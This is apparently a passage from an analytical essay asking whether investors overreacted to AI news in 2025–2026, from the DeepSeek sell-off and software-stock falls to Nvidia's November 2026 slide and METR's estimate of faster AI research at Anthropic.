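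Later data seem to fit Jevons' paradox, and Taboga calls them an example of it in practice. He estimates that weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI models, grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 7.49 trillion a year later. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later.

That goes further than the data allow. If tokens had become ten times cheaper over the year and nothing else had changed, a fourteenfold rise in use would imply an elasticity of about 1.15. But models also became much more capable, which would have raised use at any price, and reasoning models and agents use more tokens per task. Companies were also competing to build data centres. Any of these could have raised Nvidia's sales even if cheaper AI by itself lowered the demand for chips.

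More computing also doesn't guarantee more profit for Nvidia. DeepSeek had used chips with reduced capabilities, and if other developers could do the same, Nvidia might sell many chips but at lower prices. The 17% fall in its share price could reflect fears about margins as well as sales volumes.

### Reversal or later good news?

The best evidence of overreaction is that Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day, 28 January, recovering a little under half of the loss, with no news of comparable importance to explain the rise. But the rest of the chip industry recovered less. McKenna (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a massive Nvidia and tech selloff*, reported that by that afternoon Nvidia was up more than 6%, while Broadcom and the main index of chip shares had gained only slightly. If investors had overreacted about chipmakers in general, one would expect their shares to recover together.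 Prices also swing widely after a record fall, so the rebound may itself have been partly a mistake.

Over longer periods, ordinary price movements make a reversal hard to detect. Nvidia's shares would have had to rise 20% from $118.42 to reverse the fall fully, and 10% to reverse half of it. If they typically move 3% a day, they would typically move about 13% over a month of trading even without a reversal.

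The recovery could also have been a sensible response to new information. In early February, Alphabet announced plans to spend $75 billion on data centres and other lasting assets in 2025, so one of the largest buyers of computing equipment was not cutting back. Over the following weeks, reports that DeepSeek was less of a threat than people had first thought calmed investors, according to Reinicke's *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*.

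Then on 2 April, before Nvidia had closed above its old price again, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs and shares fell across the market. A researcher could try to remove the effect of this fall by calculating Nvidia's abnormal return, which is its return minus what its usual relation to the market would predict. But Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, so tariffs affect it differently from a usual market fall, and its abnormal return would still include part of the tariff shock.

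By January 2026, Reinicke reports, the shares had risen 58% since the sell-off, which implies a price of about $187. That is 31% above the price before the fall. To see how little this settles, suppose investors wanted a 15% return for holding the shares for the year:

| Right price on 27 January 2025 | What it should have grown to in a year | How far the actual price exceeded that |
| --- | --- | --- |
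| $118.42 (the whole fall was justified) | $136 | 37% |
| $130.52 (half was justified) | $150 | 25% |
| $142.62 (none was justified) | $164 | 14% |

Even if the whole fall was a mistake, Nvidia must have had good news later, because undoing the mistake would only have brought the price to $164. There was certainly plenty of good news. Just before the sell-off, Bloomberg Intelligence thought big technology companies' capital expenditure could reach $200 billion in 2025. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet alone spent about $360 billion, on Wachter and Wachter's figures. The two figures may count companies and spending differently, but a gap that wide is mostly a surprise that investors could not have known about in January 2025.

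Investors could also have been right to worry about something that didn't happen. A 17% fall is what one would expect if the news created a 34% chance that Nvidia would lose half its value. Even then, the shares would recover 66% of the time. In this simple model they would be certain to recover if the fear was baseless, so Nvidia's later success is only 1.5-to-1 evidence of an overreaction. The next-day bounce is more useful evidence because less news came with it.

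Most of the confident verdicts came from people with a stake in the answer. Hassabis, whose company was spending tens of billions on AI, called the sell-off a "massive overreaction" in January 2026. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, one of Wall Street's best-known enthusiasts for technology shares, called it a golden buying opportunity the day after it happened. He doubted that DeepSeek had built R1 for $6 million with only reduced-capacity chips, and he was right that the figure misled people. The analyst Angelo Zino was more measured, and thought the direction of the moves made sense but their size perhaps didn't.

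Mihir Desai, a Harvard professor, thought the fall might be only the beginning. He pointed out that Nvidia got nearly half its revenue from six other giant technology companies, and that investors had come to treat all seven as low-risk despite their high valuations. Neither concern had much to do with DeepSeek. If he was right, Nvidia was overpriced before the sell-off, so investors could have overestimated DeepSeek's importance and still moved the price closer to the right one.

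A moderate overreaction fits the evidence best. DeepSeek's cost figure was a month old, investors had no obvious reason to revise their view of it so sharply in a weekend, and Nvidia recovered almost half of its loss in a day. But the evidence doesn't support calling the overreaction massive, because that case rests mainly on good news that came later.

### Did investors tell winners from losers?

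If investors had simply panicked about AI, they should have sold companies that use it along with companies that supply it. Zhao (2025) tested this in a preliminary draft, *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*. A free model that firms can run on their own computers should cut the cost of using AI and help firms that don't want to send confidential data to an outside supplier.

Zhao classed 733 of 3,474 American companies as highly exposed to generative AI because transcripts of their quarterly calls with investors in 2023 and 2024 contained at least one related term, such as "ChatGPT". The sample excluded AI developers and makers of computers and chips. Zhao calculated abnormal returns from 21 to 28 January, adjusting for market-wide movements and for the usual differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

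The highly exposed companies did 1.2 percentage points better than the rest, after controls for industry, size, profitability and other traits. The gain was larger among small and young companies, which can least afford expensive AI, and among companies that do a lot of research or face close competitors, which have more to lose from leaked data. Companies that had talked only about older kinds of AI showed no significant gain. The AI developers and hardware makers that Zhao excluded had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. This is roughly what one would expect if investors were working out who would benefit from cheap models.

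The exposed companies also kept outperforming the others for another month, so the winners' gains showed no sign of reversing. But if prices had fully adjusted by 28 January, they should not have kept drifting the same way. Either investors were slow to work out the benefits or something else was helping these companies.

That second possibility is the study's main weakness. The exposed companies include two-thirds of the business services industry, which covers most software firms, and their shares tend to rise and fall together. Zhao calculates standard errors as if they moved independently, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Investors who sold chipmakers may also have bought other technology shares, whether or not those companies had any use for DeepSeek. Zhao's industry controls should remove some of this effect, and a check on the six trading days before R1's release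 found no similar gain. Because V3 had already been public for two weeks by then, the check also suggests that V3's cost claim alone had not yet led investors to favour likely users of AI.

Zhao multiplies the 1.2% by the exposed companies' combined market value of $16.7 trillion to get a gain of about $200 billion. This is probably too high, because the 1.2% average weights all companies equally, the effect was larger for small companies, and large companies account for most of the $16.7 trillion. Even $200 billion is only about a third of what Nvidia alone lost. Cheaper AI can still be good for the economy, since much of the benefit goes to consumers, private companies and foreigners.

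Investors sorted companies correctly, which is evidence against blind panic, but they may still have marked down the losers too far. Zhao's month of follow-up covers companies that use AI and includes no comparable test for Nvidia.

Chinese share prices don't settle the question, because estimates of how much they gained from DeepSeek depend on the index used for comparison. In *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch*, Li found that 152 Chinese companies connected with AI had an average abnormal return of 5.9% over the ten trading days after R1's release. Suppliers of computing power gained 15.1%, perhaps because investors expected more AI development in China, although American suppliers had fallen on the same news. But when Li measured returns against a broader index that includes more small companies, the ten-day gain for the whole group shrank to 1.1%, and the twenty-day result changed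 from a 3.6% gain to a 4.2% loss. Li also counts each company once for every day in the period, which exaggerates the precision of the results.

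## How have stocks responded to other news about AI capabilities?

Even if the DeepSeek sell-off was clearly an overreaction, a single episode would not show that investors usually overreact to AI news. Several more large moves followed in 2026, mostly in shares of software companies whose products investors feared AI would replace. Those shares fell by more than a quarter and then recovered, and many analysts concluded that the fear had been excessive.

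### What usually follows surprising news

Finance researchers have found that stock prices sometimes overreact to news and then move back, and sometimes react slowly and keep moving in the same direction. These two patterns appear over different lengths of time.

The classic evidence for overreaction is *Does the Stock Market Overreact?* (1985) by Werner De Bondt and Richard Thaler. Using about 50 years of US data, they repeatedly picked the 35 stocks that had done worst over three years and the 35 that had done best. Over the next three years, the losers beat the market by about 20% on average and the winners lagged it by about 5%. Defenders of efficient markets replied that companies that have lost much of their value are riskier, so investors should earn more for holding them.

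Over a few months, by contrast, stock prices have tended to keep moving in the direction of an earnings surprise. In *Post-Earnings-Announcement Drift* (1989), Victor Bernard and Jacob Thomas found that shares of companies with the best earnings surprises beat those with the worst by about 4% over the next 60 trading days. Investors seemed to need time to work out what the results implied. Later studies found that this drift has shrunk, especially among large companies.

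How a stock moves in the days after a news story depends a lot on whether the story contains new information. Paul Tetlock's *All the News That's Fit to Reprint* (2011) compared news stories with earlier stories about the same company. Prices moved even when a story mostly repeated old information, but part of that move tended to reverse within a week.

Stocks' responses to AI model releases have so far looked more like slow reactions. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* measures how closely each company's share price had moved with growth in AI use over the previous 13 weeks, then compares the most and least exposed fifths of companies around 29 releases from five leading labs. The most exposed companies were 0.7 percentage points ahead at the end of the day after a release and 1.7 points ahead four trading days later. Some of that gap is unrelated to the releases, because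 the most exposed companies also outperformed by about 0.3 points a week in weeks without one. After standard adjustments for company size, recent performance and similar traits, the 1.7-point gap shrinks to 0.9 points and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap showed no sign of reversing, but a week is too short to detect a reversal that takes months.

### Software shares and Claude Cowork

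Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an AI agent that can read and edit files on a user's computer, on 12 January 2026. The Decoder's *Software stocks see worst start to year since 2022* (2026) reports that shares in Intuit, which makes tax software, then fell 16% in a week, and that Adobe and Salesforce each fell more than 11%. On Friday 30 January, Anthropic added 11 plugins that adapt the agent to particular jobs, such as legal work, sales and financial analysis. The following Tuesday, a fund that tracks the software industry fell 5.7% (Gold and Towfighi, *Anthropic's new AI tool sends shudders through software stocks*, 2026).

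Investors feared that companies would use AI to build their own tools and buy fewer subscriptions. Many software firms charge for each employee who uses the product, so they would also lose revenue if their customers employed fewer people. A trader at the investment bank Jefferies called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service. Outlook Business' *SaaSpocalypse Explained* (2026) puts that Tuesday's losses at nearly $285 billion across software, financial services and asset management. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* puts the software industry's losses at $830 billion over six straight days of falls.

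Investors did distinguish between companies. The plugins covered legal work, and the stocks that fell most that Tuesday included LegalZoom (−20%), Thomson Reuters (−16%) and RELX (−14%), which owns the legal database LexisNexis. All three fell much further than the software fund. But an analyst at Mizuho Securities, quoted by The Decoder, wrote that many fund managers saw no reason to own software shares "no matter how cheap" they became. By then, a group of software companies that Morgan Stanley tracks was selling for 18 times expected profits, compared with a ten-year average of more than 55.

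The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% between late January and its April low, according to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026). If the discount rate exceeds growth by 3 points, as in the Nvidia example, a permanent cut of about one point in expected yearly growth would produce a fall of about that size. Investors could reasonably have cut their forecasts by that much in response to a tool that might let customers write their own software.

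Software stocks recovered quickly. The iShares software fund was down 30% for the year at its lowest, but it was down 12% on 18 May, according to CNA's *US software stocks rebound, seeking to loosen AI's grip*, and less than 2% on 2 June, according to CNA's *Software stocks bounce back* (2026). Software shares slipped again in June, then rose strongly over the summer. By 6 October the S&P 500 software index was at its highest since November 2025.

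Profit forecasts also rose during the recovery, but by far too little to explain all of it. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the industry's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which makes expected profits about 6% larger. CFi.CN's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) reports that the median share price among 49 software companies rose 45% from the end of June to early October. Their expected profits for the next 12 months rose only 8%, so higher expected profits explain about a fifth of the gain. Most of the rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected profit.

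The fall and recovery in software shares could mean that investors panicked and then calmed down. Investors could also have learned something about profits beyond the next year, for example from strong results in May at the database companies Snowflake and MongoDB, which suggested that AI was bringing software firms business. I think part of the fall was an overreaction, because investors sold the shares at almost any price and most of the recovery came from valuations. But the fear was about the long run, which hasn't happened yet. One strategist quoted by CNA expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when more data centres will be running and AI coding may threaten software firms more seriously.

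Investors may also have been right to sell some companies' shares, even if an index that includes them recovers fully. In May, analysts at Bank of America recommended buying ServiceNow, whose products they thought customers would find hard to replace, but said that AI had permanently damaged Salesforce's business model.

### The Citrini essay

On Sunday 22 February 2026 a small research firm, Citrini Research, published an essay called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. James van Geelen and the investor Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028. In their scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, and the displaced workers spend less. Companies that lose sales as a result cut costs by buying more AI, and the cycle repeats. By 2028 unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Bianet's *Citrini’nin 2028 senaryosu* notes that the essay was labelled as a scenario,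 not a prediction.

Kanchwala's *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral* (2026) reports that on Monday the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.7%. A software fund fell 4.8%, and IBM fell 13%, its worst day in 25 years. Shares in payment and delivery companies, which the essay had described as vulnerable, also fell. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* quotes Shah as saying he had expected only a small reaction.

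Kikar HaShabbat's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה* (2026) reports that Noah Smith called the essay a scary bedtime story and that a White House economist called it science fiction. Claudia Sahm objected more specifically that a crisis like this would bring large-scale government intervention. The cycle also depends on the money that companies save on wages going unspent. But some of it would go to customers through lower prices, and some to shareholders, who would spend or invest at least part of it. The scenario is possible, since rich shareholders spend less of each extra dollar than workers do, but the essay's claim that the cycle has "no natural brake" is too strong.

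The market-wide fall was small enough to be reasonable. If the scenario would cost shareholders 38%, a 1% fall means that investors raised its probability by less than three percentage points. It is harder to say why they should have raised it at all, because the essay contained an argument but no new facts about AI. Tetlock's findings imply that at least some of the move should have reversed within days, and it did. FXStreet's *Despite NASDAQ sell-off, software stocks recoup losses on Thursday* (2026) reports that software shares rose on each of the next three days.

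The rebound didn't last. The iShares fund was down about 24% for the year just after the essay and 30% at its April low, so someone who bought after the Monday fall was down about 8% at that low. By 18 May, 12 weeks after the essay, the same buyer was up about 16%. A 5% gain would have reversed the Monday fall, so most of the later movement had other causes. Whether the fall looks like an overreaction depends on whether one checks after three days, two months or three months.

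The essay may not have caused the largest fall, which was IBM's. IBM sells mainframes and helps companies maintain old software, much of it written in COBOL, a programming language that many banks still use. Anthropic had been promoting Claude as a way to modernise COBOL systems, and CNBC covered this on the same Monday.

### A study of capability news

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, studied how investors in 31 companies responded to this kind of announcement. Eight of the companies, including IBM and Accenture, maintain and modernise old computer systems for clients. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that rely on such systems. The comparison group is seven large software and cloud companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce.

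Gong calculated abnormal returns relative to the comparison group. The table gives the average from the day before each event to the day after it.

| Event in 2026 | Companies that service old systems | Financial companies that use them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 January: Anthropic signals a move into services | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: investors respond to the code-modernisation news | −6.4% | −2.6% |
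| 5 March: Anthropic publishes research on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The February result makes economic sense, because AI that rewrites old code cheaply threatens the companies that charge for that work, while it should eventually save banks money. But the banks' stocks fell too, and the difference between the groups is only marginally significant. In a regression that also accounts for how often each company's filings mention old systems, service companies' returns were 2.6 points lower, with a t-statistic of −1.95. A gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Gong calls the exercise exploratory.

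The evidence is weaker than that for three reasons. Almost all of the February fall happened on the 23rd, the day of the Citrini sell-off. Measured from the 24th, the service companies lost only 0.9%, so the study can't separate the effect of Anthropic's news from that of the essay. Gong also chose the February event for the regression partly because it separated the groups most clearly, which makes a low p-value more likely. And the comparison group includes Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, which were among the companies hit hardest by fears about AI. The abnormal returns therefore show how a company did relative to others affected by the same fears, and a bank could appear to fall just because software shares rebounded. The study also stops three days after each event, so it can't show whether investors overreacted.

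### Anthropic's revenue, GPT-6 Astra and the calls to slow down

In mid-August 2026, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue had exceeded $11.5 billion. Investors took this as a sign that companies were moving their software budgets to AI tools. CFi.CN's *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大幅回调* (2026) lists falls of 4.5% at GitLab, 3.9% at Elastic and 7% at Health Catalyst, though Health Catalyst had its own problems and had lost 23% in one day after a weak forecast ten days earlier. The software index went on to have its best quarter since 2020, whereas post-earnings drift would have predicted further falls as investors absorbed the revenue figure. The revenue was real and still growing, but AI companies and software companies turned out to be able to grow at the same time.

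The launch of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on Thursday 3 September, moved shares in different directions. On Tuesday 8 September, the first trading day after Jensen Huang called the model AGI, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, rose 15%; SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%; and Nvidia fell 2%, according to Roytburg. The analyst Gil Luria said the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead.

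CoreWeave's debt may explain much of the size of its gain. If a company has $100 of assets and $80 of debt, its shares are worth $20, and a 3% rise in the value of its assets lifts the shares to $23, a gain of 15%. So a modest improvement in OpenAI's prospects as a customer could justify a large rise in CoreWeave's shares. Nvidia's 2% fall is within the range of an ordinary day, and a director had also just filed to sell up to $1 billion of its shares. The fall is therefore weak evidence either that investors disbelieved Huang or that they had already priced in AGI.

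No one can yet judge whether CoreWeave's jump was too large. AI infrastructure shares had been sliding for some time by 25 November (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*), so a lower CoreWeave price now would reflect that slide more than the September news.

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk agreed with him. The asset manager Invesco argued that demand for computing depends on both better models and wider use of existing ones, and that a real slowdown would threaten demand from better models. It expected investors to sell cloud and data-centre companies and perhaps buy software. But it called the episode "another air pocket", like DeepSeek and the 2026 release of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model. It thought any effect on the investment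 boom would be short-lived.

Invesco says only that these earlier scares came with bouts of volatility, and gives no price changes for Kimi K3 or the slowdown calls. Software shares reached new highs within a month, as Invesco expected, but they had been rising since late June. The evidence so far supports Invesco's scepticism about the labs' intentions. In September it put Anthropic's planned infrastructure spending at nearly $520 billion, and Anthropic's commitments were far larger by the time the company listed in November, although the two totals may not count the same things.

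### Do investors overreact as a rule?

The table collects the episodes with measured price changes and adds the average over 29 model releases for comparison.

| News | First move | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Cowork plugins, 30 January 2026 | Software fund −5.7% on 3 February | Fell further until April, then recovered nearly all of the year's losses by 2 June |
| Citrini essay, 22 February 2026 | Software fund −4.8% and IBM −13% on 23 February | Software rose for three days, fell to about 8% below its 23 February close in April, and was 16% above it by 18 May |
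| Anthropic's revenue, mid-August 2026 | GitLab −4.5%, Elastic −3.9% | Software index at its highest since November 2025 by 6 October |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3–8 September 2026 | CoreWeave +15%, Nvidia −2% | Too tangled up with the November fall to judge |
| 29 model releases, 2024–26 | Most exposed companies 0.7 points ahead of the least exposed after two trading days | 1.7 points ahead after six |

The three falls in software shares eventually reversed, and the average release had a small effect that grew over the following week. These cases do not show that investors systematically overreact. The three reversals aren't independent, because they all happened in the same industry and year, and the recovery between April and October undid the first two together. If one development caused that recovery, such as evidence that customers were keeping their subscriptions, the table contains only about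 one independent reversal.

A bigger problem is that people choose which episodes to cite after seeing how prices moved. People don't use Invesco's phrase "air pocket" for a fall that turned out to be permanent. Suppose there were 20 sharp falls on AI news and investors had priced every one of them correctly on average. About half would still be followed by a rise by chance, so a list of the ten most memorable recoveries would not be evidence of overreaction. Journalists also choose companies after seeing their prices. A report on software shares that fell after Anthropic's revenue news, for example, leaves out those that rose.

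The software fund's gain of nearly 42% by early June is measured from its April low, a date nobody could have picked in advance. Even a share that moves at random, typically by 2% a day, will on average end a 100-day period about 15% above its lowest close. The fund gained much more than that, but part of any gain measured from a low comes from the choice of starting point.

Almost all of the famous cases are also falls. If investors overreact to AI news, they should push some prices too high as well, and those prices should later drop. On 6 October, the Philadelphia index of chip companies was up 87.5% for the year, while the software index was up only 5%. A test for overreaction should examine the rises in chip shares as carefully as the falls in software shares.

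A fair test would fix the list of events, the comparison group and the time periods in advance, and it would need many events. If shares typically fall 5% at first and recover half of that over the next two months, the gain is 2.5%. But an industry's shares commonly drift about 10% from the rest of the market over two months for unrelated reasons, so a researcher would need about 60 independent episodes to distinguish the reversal from that noise. The 29 releases in the table happened within two years, which leaves room for only about 11 separate two-month periods.

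## What did the fall in AI stocks in November 2026 show?

By the close on 20 November 2026, Nvidia had lost almost half of its October value and the Nasdaq nearly a fifth. During the same weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and several well-known forecasters concluded that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. Most of the news behind the fall concerned a scandal, an election and the cost of data centres, so the fall is weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI, but it does show that AI shares can drop sharply while AI progress speeds up.

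### From 29 October to 3 December

AI shares had been sliding since early October, which the Associated Press's *Internal probe into CEO Jensen Huang and 'foreign intelligence'* (2026) attributed to growing fears of a bubble. On 29 October, news broke that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore. The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies considered her a Chinese asset. China called this a smear, and Huang later said he did not believe she was a spy or that he had given her confidential information.

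Democrats won the midterm elections of 3 November by a wide margin, and voters in many places backed limits on data centres. The Dow rose 3% the next day. On 5 November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4%, the Nasdaq 5.5% and Nvidia 9.3%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board announced an inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang, and on 12 November he resigned. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's listing, the Nasdaq fell 5.3%. Nvidia closed at about $125.50, down from an October high of $243.37. By then the Securities and Exchange Commission was also investigating the company's accounts.

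The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and Nvidia rose 31.5%, its biggest one-day gain in 23 years, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. It lost 5.9% on 24 November, when the US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and another 3.9% on 25 November, when S&P Global warned that it might cut Nvidia's credit rating. AI shares then partly recovered, but on 1 December Nvidia was still about 34% below its record close. It fell another 3% the next day after members of Congress criticised Huang's testimony.

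Reports disagree about when the Nasdaq entered a correction, which is a fall of more than 10% from a recent peak. NDTV Profit (2026) presents it as the result of the three weeks of losses up to 20 November, while Stanciuc dates it to 5 November. The closing levels support Stanciuc:

| Date | Nasdaq close | Below the October record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October record | about 27,600 | |
| 4 November | about 25,700 | 7% |
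| 5 November | 24,315 | 12% |
| 20 November | between about 22,100 and 23,000 | 17 to 20% |
| 27 November | 24,130 | 13% |
| 3 December | 24,773 | 10% |

The last figure comes from Xinhua's *纽约股市三大股指3日涨跌不一* (2026). The 27 November level is calculated from the weekly change in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). The record and the levels for 4 and 20 November are estimates from rounded percentages.

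The Nasdaq ended 3 December about 2% above its close on 5 November, so after Huang's exit and return, and the panic in between, it was roughly where the post-election fall had left it. All of the net loss since its record high came before the board opened its inquiry.

### Which causes fit the dates?

The scandal can't have started the slide, because more than half of Nvidia's loss came before it. *Stocks sink as Jensen Huang sugar high fades* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 25 November Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion since the October peak, including nearly $1 trillion since the scandal broke.

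Huang's reinstatement gives a rough measure of how much his absence mattered. Nvidia's shares fell by about $118 between the October high and 20 November. They regained about $40 when he came back, but lost about $16 of that over the next two days. So his absence explains perhaps a third of the fall, or less. The scandal as a whole may explain more, because his return didn't end the accounting investigation or satisfy Congress.

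A one-day gain of almost $1 trillion is a lot to attribute to one chief executive, but Huang may matter more than most. Dozens of executives report directly to him, and he built CUDA, the software ecosystem that helps keep customers on Nvidia's chips. The Korea Times' *Nvidia's shares slide as chip giant probes CEO over spy claims* (2026) reports that most analysts had not expected his resignation, so it was also new information for the market.

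But investors may also have been pricing in government protection. The board consulted senior government officials before reinstating him, and Zvi writes in *AI #196* that President Trump intervened because the market had dropped so much. Bomey quotes a fund manager who spoke of a "Jensen Huang stock put". A put is a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price, so it protects against a fall. If investors concluded on 23 November that the government would step in when AI shares fell far enough, part of the 31.5% was the value of that protection.

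The post-election fall is easier to connect to fears of regulation, because companies in the supply chain for data centres lost the most. AMD, which sells AI chips, lost 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and GE Vernova, which supplies power equipment, 7.5%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2 to 4%. Rahman (2026), in *Nvidia spy drama sparks second stock market shock in a week*, also attributes the losses to worries that the Democrats' victory could slow construction.

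The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. On 4 November, investors knew who had won and bought shares. They may have needed another day to notice the local ballot measures or work out their effect on chip sales. After the two days, the S&P 500 was about where it had been before the election, while AI shares were much lower. That looks more like investors moving money out of AI than alarm about the economy.

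Interest rates explain less of the fall than the headlines suggest. The ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.90% to 4.84% on 5 November, then rose to 4.92% by late on 23 November. If the discount rate exceeds a share's expected growth by 3 percentage points, a rise of 0.08 points lowers the share's price by about 2.6%. The Nasdaq fell between 5% and 9% from 5 to 20 November, and Nvidia fell by a third from 6 November. Yields then rose faster, to 5.08% on 2 December, while AI shares recovered. Krishna Guha of Evercore ISI, an investment bank, thought that the Federal Reserve's rate rises were not the main cause of the stress in AI shares, but that the two had not coincided by chance.

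Higher yields may matter more for the companies' borrowing. In The Standard (2026), the European Central Bank warns that AI-related debt is opaque, partly because firms in the AI supply chain own stakes in each other and promise to buy from each other. Suppose an AI lab agrees to pay a cloud company $30 billion a year. The cloud company borrows against that promise to buy chips, and the chipmaker spends some of its profit on shares in the lab. To a lender, the cloud company appears to have a large, steady customer, but that customer's money comes partly from the chipmaker, whose profit depends on the cloud company's orders. Trouble at any of the three would therefore spread to the others, and outsiders couldn't easily add up the losses.

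These links can also make one fall in share prices lead to another, because lower prices make it harder for a lab to raise money. Funding was still available in early December, when Amazon was seeking $13 billion through convertible notes (debt that lenders can exchange for shares).

Worries about debt and returns didn't arise on a single day, so we can't use daily price changes to test whether they caused the fall. But they fit the long slide in October, which began before the scandal and the election.

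### Had the shares already claimed the gains?

Goldman Sachs, quoted by NDTV Profit, dates the weakness to June and says that companies tied to AI infrastructure have since gone through a "significant de-rating", meaning that investors pay less for each dollar of expected profit. This can happen while share prices rise. A share that costs $200 and is expected to earn $5 a year sells for 40 times its expected profit. If the expected profit rises to $8 and the price to $240, the owner has gained 20%, but the share sells for only 30 times its expected profit. Nvidia could therefore reach a record price in October during the de-rating.

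Goldman argues that AI has added far more to company profits and market values than to GDP, and that AI share prices already reflect expectations of large productivity gains across the economy. This is most true of companies that profit directly from the infrastructure boom, so any sign that the gains will be smaller or later would hurt them most. The argument could be right even if AI eventually delivers a great deal, because it concerns the expectations already in the price.

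Goldman is also concerned about what happens when growth in capital expenditure slows. According to figures Wachter and Wachter collected, the big cloud companies' capital expenditure roughly doubles in 2026 and grows by another 44% in 2027. A 44% rise would still be very large, but an investor who had expected spending to double again would have to cut their forecast for every supplier. Goldman expects a test of this kind by early 2027.

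The economic data are consistent with this account. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and business investment drove much of that. Buying chips and building data centres raises GDP immediately, whether or not the data centres ever make other firms more productive. Productivity grew faster over the summer than economists expected, but one good quarter is weak evidence about the cause.

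Goldman doesn't think valuations had reached the excesses of the 1990s. *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times expected earnings on 1 December, its lowest multiple since 2023. That looks cheap only if the earnings last. If a fifth of them came from a temporary burst of AI spending, the multiple of lasting earnings would be about 21. Goldman calls the persistence of profits the key question, which nobody could answer in November.

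### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, the day of the first big fall. Zvi's account already covered the doubling of pace and the redactions, but how much weight investors should have given METR's estimate depends partly on how METR reached it.

METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and conducted around 15 staff interviews. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and included models the company had not released. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and thought most of the speed-up came from AI's help with research. In a companion review of Anthropic's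 August risk report, METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this risk.

The softer evidence is harder to interpret. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that were true, one might expect progress to have sped up much more than twofold. Either people overrate their gains, or research also depends on things that faster staff can't speed up. METR also limits its estimate to "well-specified tasks", and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes its finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

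Forecasters reacted strongly. In August, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had said that its forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its forecasters predict when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it likely in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put the chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

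The METR report was the biggest reason. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the doubling, and the forecasters converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. A simple extension of recent progress pointed to July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty about the model's parameters. An extension of staff's own productivity estimates pointed to mid-2028. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

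Others thought this went too far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Naam reports that AI completes, with 80% success, tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of the length that benchmark scores suggest. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This seems to conflict with METR's conclusion, although METR ruled out only training compute, and inputs also include staff and computing for experiments.

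### Why didn't the faster progress support prices?

Before 5 November, much of what METR saw was private, so prices could hardly have reflected it. After that date its conclusions were public, though most of the best evidence behind them was not. An event study would normally measure the report's effect by how prices moved that day, but the report came out during one of the worst sell-offs since April 2025, so its effect is impossible to isolate. The ten-year yield fell, as Andrews and Farboodi found it did around model releases, but yields also fall when investors sell shares and buy safe assets.

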